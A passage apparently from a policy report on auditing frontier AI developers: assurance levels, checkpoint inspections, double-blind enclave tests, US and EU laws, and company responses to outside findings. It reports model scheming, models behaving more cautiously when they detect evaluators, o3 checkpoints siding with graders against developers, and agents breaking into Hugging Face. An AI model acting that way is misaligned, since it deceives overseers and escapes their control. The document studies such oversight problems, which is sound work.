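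| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, the hardware itself, and sites and staff at short notice | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat |

The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

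The paper calls level 1 "the peak of current practices in AI", and only some recent assessments reach it. Evaluators usually had a short time with one system, under a contract negotiated for that assessment, and could do little to check what the company told them. Some other professions would not call this an audit. Level 2 needed agreed methods and better ways to protect trade secrets, which the paper expected to be ready by mid-2026. METR's investigation at OpenAI used some level 2 material, including internal transcripts and interviews with researchers, but it lasted six days and covered one incident.

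Dependable technology for level 3 doesn't exist yet. To rule out a hidden training run, an auditor would have to account for nearly all of the company's computing power, using records that the company could not forge. Level 3 also requires funding from outside the audited company and an oversight body that can inspect the audit. Level 4 adds tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and several audit teams that share no tools or dependencies. Brundage and colleagues compare level 4 to verifying an arms-control treaty, and suggest that an agreement between the United States and China might need it. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon.

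Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including AVERI and METR. This is a reason for some caution about their view of how much auditing the industry needs, but not about their admission that nobody can yet offer the two highest levels.

### One claim at each level

A developer might claim that its filter blocks help with biological weapons. A level 1 auditor has three weeks and an interface to test this. The auditor sends dangerous requests with the filter off, to confirm that the model could answer them, and then with the filter on. If the filter blocks them, the auditor can report that it found no easy way past the filter in three weeks. It still has to trust the developer that customers get the same filter.

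At level 2, the auditor spends months on the claim. It repeats a sample of the developer's filter tests, asks engineers who is able to grant exemptions, and checks statistically that the model it tested is the one on sale. It can then report that the filter worked on the systems it sampled. That could be enough to call the filter a verified control, but only for those systems and months.

Sampling can still miss a gap. If the developer runs 40 systems and the filter is missing from two of them, an auditor who picks ten at random will overlook both with probability

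(30 ÷ 40) × (29 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.56

Automatic monitoring covers every system the developer has, so a level 3 auditor doesn't have to rely on a sample. If the developer loosened the filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, the monitoring would detect this and the auditor's certificate would lapse until someone had reviewed the change. The auditor could vouch for the filter across the company for as long as the monitoring ran, provided the developer hadn't tampered with it.

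At Level 4, inspectors could arrive at a data centre unannounced, and hardware checks could reveal a secret copy of the model running without the filter. The auditor could then support the claim even to a government that assumed the developer was lying.

Higher audit levels mainly give more confidence that the developer's account of its filter is true. Even a level 4 auditor could vouch for the filter only against attacks that people had tried.

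### Assessing the training run

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should examine how a developer trained a model as well as the final model. Its main concern is scheming, the subject of DeepMind's safety case. According to Apollo, tests of the final model would miss scheming only if the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other situations. Earlier in training, the same model may have been worse at choosing when to misbehave or easier to understand, so an old checkpoint might contain evidence that the final model no longer shows. Apollo is "very uncertain" about this, but considers it likely enough to justify examining earlier checkpoints.

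It proposes three tiers of access:

- **Checkpoint tests.** The developer runs the evaluator's tests on intermediate versions and returns the transcripts, or lets the evaluator question those versions directly.
- **Data inspections.** The evaluator examines the example answers, practice tasks and rewards used in training, and the model's attempts at the tasks.
- **Process reviews.** The developer keeps a record of each problem it noticed during training and how it responded.

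Data inspections can show whether a model schemed during its real training, which checkpoint tests can't. Scheming during training is more worrying than scheming in an artificial test because the model may have been rewarded for it repeatedly. Process reviews can show how often a developer responded to alarming reasoning by training the model on more pleasant examples. Doing this once is sensible, but many rounds may teach the model to write reassuring reasoning without changing what it aims to do.

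Apollo distinguishes two kinds of secret, training data and algorithms. Training data are valuable only in bulk, so the developer can keep them on its own machines and limit how much leaves. An algorithm may fit into a sentence or two, and once an evaluator has learned it, only a confidentiality agreement protects the developer. Apollo therefore suggests starting with an outdated training run, or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

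There is some evidence that checkpoints are informative. Apollo tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. According to MINT Research, in one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with its grader against its developer's wishes 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier version. Training can therefore change such behaviour a great deal. But Apollo is worried about behaviour that disappears before training ends, and this result isn't an example of that, because a test of the late version alone would have found the problem.

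Apollo concedes several difficulties. Nobody has yet caught a scheming model outside an experiment, so nobody knows the right test for one. Developers are reluctant to open their training to evaluators without a proven method, but evaluators can't develop a method without seeing real training. People also disagree about how much corrective training is too much. MINT Research cites a further objection from a reader, Alex Mallen, who suggested that scheming might begin while a model is in use and found this "somewhat more plausible than deceptive alignment arising during training". If scheming does begin during use, even a perfect record of the training run would not show it.

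Anthropic monitors its training for such problems. But according to MINT Research, it wrote in its risk update for Mythos Preview that it had not measured how effective its checks were, and that they had not caught every faulty practice task before the model trained on it. Developers may reply that they already do this work and understand their own training better than any outsider, but an outside assessor could at least tell readers how much the checks missed. Apollo, which hopes to carry out such assessments itself, says evaluators could work during training and so would not delay a release.

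### A test that neither side can read

In the summer of 2026, AVERI worked with Google and OpenMined to test Gemini using a method meant to protect both sides' secrets. An evaluator wants to hide its questions because a developer that saw them might train a later model on them, even by accident. The developer wants to hide the model's weights and the code that runs it, and normally one of the two has to reveal its secrets to the other.

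In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) put both secrets into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory with a key the computer's owner can't read. The chip also carries a secret number from the factory, which it uses to sign a hash of the software it is running. Before sending any data, each side can compare that hash with the one it expects to check what the enclave will do with the data.

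The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together and prepare their material.
2. One of them starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side obtains the signed hash and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they can exchange a dummy model and dummy questions to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real material and code, and may black out parts of the code.
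6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one side or both, as they chose beforehand.

A line in the blacked-out code could copy the questions and send them to Google. To prevent this, OpenMined's software restricts hidden code to an approved list of basic operations. None of these can send data out of the enclave, so an evaluator can approve the code without being able to read it.

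AVERI used questions that no model had processed before, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about content harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that an earlier trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute used only public material, so neither side risked exposing secrets.

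Trask and colleagues openly describe how the pilot fell short of its design. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or restrict it to the approved list, because rewriting Gemini's software to use only public building blocks would have taken too much work. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its public source code to confirm that it matched, because each build includes a private signing key.

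The main weakness is Google's own role. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them. Here the cloud provider was Google, the company from which AVERI wanted to hide its questions. Google's services also signed and verified the report of what the enclave was running, so AVERI had to trust Google for part of the proof that Google couldn't see the questions.

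This probably isn't a fatal weakness. The security firm NCC Group (2025) found no major vulnerabilities in Google's enclave system, though Google had hired it to do the review. NCC Group's *Public Report* describes a version of the system that worked with a separate verification service from Intel. A later test could use such a service instead of relying on Google for verification.

AVERI saw only the model's answers, so even a perfect enclave would leave it with black-box access. AVERI would also need a way to confirm that the weights Google loaded were the ones customers use. Because nobody published a score, the public doesn't know how safely the model answered.

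Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also an easy model to start with. It is small enough to run on a single chip, and Google was already releasing newer models by July, as *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) shows. The largest models need many chips, and Trask and colleagues have yet to connect enclaves on that scale. The encryption should slow computing by less than 5 percent. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort.

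In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect double-blind evaluation to be most useful for highly sensitive tests, such as those that cover cybersecurity or are run by governments. That seems right, because a government that tests for attack skills may have test questions it can't show to any company.

### What more access does not cure

An evaluator with complete access still needs a sound way to measure danger. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. In some of the most relevant studies, people attempt a task with or without a model's help, and researchers compare the results. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and found methodological problems at every stage of such studies. Shared libraries of tasks are beginning to help. Until evaluators agree on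 methods, two competent auditors with the same access could reach different conclusions.

Models may also behave differently for auditors. Krywko describes an experiment in which the non-profit Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The average effects were small, but models tended to answer supposed employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not. Access to a model's full reasoning text is less useful to an evaluator if the text omits something that influenced the model's answer.

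Qualified people are scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role, because nobody can check work they don't understand. OpenAI once asked outsiders to check its methods instead of running their own worst-case tests. It argued that few organisations outside the big AI companies had the equipment and skills for such tests. That was fair, but it meant the outsiders could judge only the experiments OpenAI had chosen to run.

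Outside evaluators also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. A week is long enough to run existing tests, but usually too short to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Access to internal documents is also of little use if evaluators have no time to read them. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version it releases may differ from the one the evaluators received.

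The same thing happens after release. Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters several times in the twelve weeks before its successor came out, and a level 2 audit could easily have taken longer than those twelve weeks.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit conclusions to expire. Each certificate would name the model version, safeguard settings and product it covers, and lapse if any of them changed materially. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as management once or twice a year, look again after a new release or a serious incident, and leave daily changes to automatic monitoring. Deciding which changes are material is difficult, since developers adjust their systems constantly and nobody has agreed on a threshold. An 85 percent cut in biology blocks would presumably qualify, but a reworded instruction to the model might matter just as much, and an auditor may not know until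 someone has tested it.

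## Legal duties, and what companies do with outside findings

METR's investigators could examine OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 only because OpenAI invited them. A law can require developers to allow such examinations, but most AI laws require less. From weakest to strongest, the requirements in these laws are to publish a safety report, make it truthful, let an outsider check it, and act on what the outsider finds.

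Three US states have passed laws of this kind. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits it with inspiring the other two, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The European Union has its AI Act and an accompanying voluntary code of practice. The White House has reached an accord with six companies, and members of Congress have introduced the FRONTIER Act.

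| Rule | Who has the heaviest duties | Outside check | What follows from the check | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | None required | Nothing | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | None required | Nothing | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | The developer publishes a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
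| EU AI Act and code | Providers of models with systemic risk | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | The Commission can demand changes | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Six signatories | An auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 | A board committee reviews compliance | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months | The developer replies in writing within 14 days | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

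### Publishing a report

The three state laws share most of their wording and cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

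Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. When it deploys a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It can do this in a system card. The law doesn't require outside evaluators, so a developer that used none can report that it used none. The law also sets no standard for the developer's own tests.

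A developer does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use, because the duty applies only to deployed models, meaning those available to someone outside the company. The developer must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see those summaries.

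Singer and colleagues explain this light approach. Lawmakers risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by making companies produce evidence that can guide later laws. The law lets companies design their own risk management, since they have much of the expertise, and relies on government to verify their claims.

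The statute gives the government few ways to verify what companies report. Officials receive incident reports, the summaries on internal use and complaints from employees, but the act doesn't empower any agency to test a model or send in an auditor. Singer and colleagues accept that California will have to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models. They know the law well and have some stake in it. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another the California office that receives the reports, and one of the advisers now works at OpenAI.

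The incident reports may also miss important events. In California, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in might still qualify under another heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk. But a company could reasonably argue that the break-in doesn't meet that definition.

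New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Large developers must also pay the running costs of the state office that enforces the act.

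Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California requires developers to report to the public, whereas similar duties under the EU AI Act require them to report directly to regulators. The California rule is more useful to outside readers, although companies may be more candid with a regulator in private.

### Publishing it truthfully

All three state laws forbid developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not misrepresent how they follow their own frameworks. The bans don't apply to statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

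Such a ban should deter a company from reporting a favorable result to hide an adverse one. It does much less to prevent weak elicitation, because a developer that accurately reports a poor test can plead good faith. The state's lawyers could argue that relying on such a test was unreasonable, but they would need an accepted standard for a good test.

Someone also has to notice a false statement before the state can penalize it. California and Illinois bar companies from retaliating against safety employees who report violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this isn't enough, and that without third-party verification the state may enforce the law only in "fairly egregious" cases. The advocacy group is probably right, because outsiders can't tell a misleading sentence about an unpublished test from an accurate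 one. California's maximum fine is also small. At $1 million, it is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company the law counts as large.

### Letting someone check it

A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 required yearly audits by independent third parties, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page on the legislation tracker LegiPlex. The enacted version has no such requirement. Of the three states, only Illinois has adopted one, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

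Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and safety reports, describes any material deviation, recommends improvements and assesses the company's internal controls.

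The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factory owners in Gujarat did before the reform. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer.

The rules on access are stronger. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including the full text of documents the company published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, with an explanation of the redactions. State officials also receive the redacted copy.

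The rules the auditor must check include the ban on false statements, so a conscientious auditor could compare a company's public claims about a model with the evidence in its files. That would make misleading sentences easier to notice. But the act doesn't require the auditor to test a model.

The EU comes closer to requiring outside tests. Under the AI Act, companies must evaluate any general-purpose model that poses systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. The Code of Practice sets out one way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models as well. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early enough and failed to find a qualified evaluator.

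Both exceptions could become large. Developers already often judge one model by comparing it with another, as Anthropic did in part when it compared Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5. The other exception depends on who counts as qualified, and the EU was still working on that in the summer of 2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for 15 July, on the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators should have. The Commission can also appoint its own independent experts to evaluate a model, so it doesn't have to rely on evaluators that the companies choose.

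The White House accord is looser, and it set no dates when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the White House published on 3 December. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

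The pledges are voluntary, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies are also due to hire them a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. An auditor that starts on time may therefore have no standards to audit against, though it could use the month to criticise drafts of them.

### Why a compliance audit is not a danger test

The Illinois audit will show whether a company follows its own policy. It won't show whether that policy would catch a dangerous model.

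In the invented example of the browser attacks, a reader still saw a 26 percent chance that the model had the capability after a clean report, because the test was weak and the company might have left out results. If a compliance auditor confirmed that the company had run the test its policy required and had published the result, that would remove only the worry about omissions, and the reader's estimate would fall to 21 percent. A sound outside test that found nothing would lower the estimate to about 4 percent.

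A company can also make a compliance audit easier to pass by promising less. Many of the frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025 lost points for vague wording, and a company can hardly breach a promise that it "may consider" something. In Illinois, a developer may weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Mandatory audits could even encourage vaguer promises, because an auditor can more easily show that a company broke a specific one.

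Compliance audits are still worth having because they can find breaches that outsiders can't detect by testing the public product. An auditor might discover that a team skipped a required test to meet a launch date, or that the company exempted its internal systems from a safeguard it had promised to apply everywhere.

### Confidential government testing

Governments can test models for dangerous capabilities, but outside readers learn little from a test if both its result and its rules are secret. The Trump administration issued an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. It also developed a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to new models, but has kept that framework confidential.

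In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked the president to release the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but argued that the public should know the standards and how the process works. They also warned that sharing a framework only with the largest AI companies could help those companies influence their regulators and strengthen their hold on the market.

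If the government stays silent whatever it finds, a reader who began at 30 percent should stay there. The reader might learn more from the release of a tested model, because the government might have stopped a dangerous one. If it would stop 90 percent of models that have the ability and 5 percent of those that don't, a release would lower the reader's belief to 4 percent, as much as a published result from the sound test would. If it would stop only 10 percent of models that have the ability and none of the others, a release would lower belief only to 28 percent. Readers who haven't seen the framework can't tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

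Secrecy lets officials use classified questions, and it may help them persuade a company to fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. The fix protects people who never hear of the test, though it gives them no evidence. The government could still publish its standards while keeping its questions secret.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a compromise for private evaluators that governments could copy. The company and the body that oversees the evaluator would get the full report, while the public would get a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. Readers would then at least know that someone had tested for the ability and whether they had found it.

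### Acting on the result

The FRONTIER Act goes further towards making companies respond than any other American rule or proposal. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees that day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, for developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The very largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate. The department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not pass its compliance audit by committing to almost nothing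 in its framework.

The verifier would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not suppress bad news. Within 14 days, the company would have to describe in writing what it had done, or intended to do, about the recommended fixes. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough, and the company would have to pass this opinion to the government. Officials could order a further assessment to reproduce a finding or check a fix.

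A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding.

The bill is less forceful about dangers that are serious but not imminent. The company must respond to the verifier's recommendations, but later regulations will decide when it must carry them out. The test of adequate mitigation is also hard to apply. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, and a very dangerous model could pass if its expected benefits were enormous.

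The public would see a redacted version of each assessment, and the government could review redactions that seemed too broad. But the bill doesn't require the company to publish its reply. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a more open arrangement for voluntary assessments, in which both the evaluator's recommendations and the developer's responses are public. It warns against exit clauses, which may encourage a developer to take part but let it block the publication of adverse findings.

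The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects, and Trahan's office says this is meant to include the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The first audit under Illinois's law might then never happen. The federal ban on false statements would be narrower than the state bans, since it would cover only statements in a report on a model that the developer knows are false.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill, which CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes as the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also discussed setting up an industry body to test models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory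 Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

That authority can fine brokers and expel them from the business. An AI standards body would need similar powers, or a company that failed its tests could release the model anyway. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation needs to come with measurement standards, a way to report failures to people outside the company and an obligation to fix them. Otherwise, she said, it could become a "checkbox exercise".

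### What companies have done with outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined how companies respond to evaluators they are mostly free to ignore. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

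The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. For 154 of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate response on the public record. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company documented publicly and attributed explicitly.

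This is a demanding definition, and the 86 percent doesn't mean that companies ignored 86 percent of the hazards. Suppose they took adequate action on a share *a* of the findings, and publicly linked the action to the finding in a share *c* of those cases. The study can observe only the product of the two:

a × c = 25/179 ≈ 0.14

If companies always gave credit when they acted on a finding, they acted on 14 percent of the findings. If they gave credit half the time, the share was 28 percent, and if they gave it one time in five, 70 percent. The study therefore shows that companies acted on at least 14 percent of the findings, but it sets almost no upper limit.

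Companies have ordinary reasons not to credit outside findings. Describing a fix can help attackers, and one new filter may address several findings, including some that the company's own staff had already made. The sample may also leave out successes, because when an evaluator reports a flaw privately before release and the developer fixes it, the evaluator may never publish the finding. The newest findings dated from August 2026, so companies had only a few months to respond before the study appeared.

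The measure can also overstate how well companies respond, because a company's description of a new safeguard counts as a response whether or not the safeguard works. Unless someone outside the company has tested the safeguard, the announcement is also a vendor finding.

Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence that companies respond consistently in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. These objections don't refute that claim, and it matters to anyone who has to rely on published evidence. An insurer can't distinguish a company that quietly fixed most of the hazards from one that fixed very few, and an evaluator can't tell which of its findings still need work.

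Governments did little more. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

They also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI companies might respond more consistently if evaluation came with formal rules, inspired by those in the other industries, for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. For example, when the US National Transportation Safety Board sends the Department of Transportation a safety recommendation, the department must answer in writing within 90 days and give its reasons if it refuses to carry it out.

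No AI developer has a comparable duty to answer METR or the UK institute. The FRONTIER Act would create such a duty towards licensed verifiers, but companies' replies could stay confidential, so a repeat of the study might find almost as few public responses.

### The case against mandatory audits

The demands on engineers' time and the risk of a delayed launch probably matter more to a developer than the cost of an audit, though cost is the most obvious objection. Brundage and colleagues' estimates for an audit that looks at internal records start at roughly $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of revenue for any company that Illinois requires to have an audit.

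The Illinois law gives companies little financial reason to comply. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, so a company might save as much by skipping its first audit as it paid in fines, though its reputation would suffer and later fines could reach $3 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine could grow by $1 million a day.

Bogen's worry about box-ticking is better supported. Gujarat already required audits before its reform, but auditors passed most of the plants that broke the limit on particulates. A mandatory audit can therefore be worse than none, because it gives a false result official standing. But the reform worked without dropping the mandate, and Illinois could likewise change who chooses and pays its auditors. The FRONTIER Act would let officials order repeat assessments and revoke a verifier's licence, although the developer would still choose its verifier.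 It would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct, so losing the licence would be the main penalty for careless work.

The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve by drafting a better law. The White House accord gives six companies four weeks to hire auditors from a very small field. If several governments require audits at once, companies may end up with auditors who know little about AI and mostly handle paperwork. Lawmakers have tried to allow for the shortage by delaying the requirements. Illinois waits until 2028, and the FRONTIER Act's assessments would begin a year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. The bill also calls for a yearly report on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are. Setting a firm date may itself increase the supply of auditors, since few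 people will train for a profession without guaranteed clients.

The revenue thresholds largely prevent another outcome critics fear, that audits will entrench the largest companies, which can most easily afford them. In Illinois, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue needs no audit. The greater danger is that the largest companies will write the standards. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI set up the testing body they have discussed, their rivals may have to pass tests designed around the three companies' methods.

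Finally, there is no agreed way to audit a leading AI developer, and a law that prescribed today's methods might keep them in use after they had stopped working. This is the risk of acting early in the dilemma that Singer and colleagues describe. It is a good reason to keep the details out of the statute, but a weaker reason to require nothing. Lawmakers could, for example, require developers to respond publicly to serious findings by recognised evaluators, while letting them withhold details that would help an attacker. This would cost far less than an audit and would not depend on an agreed method, but none of the three state laws requires it.
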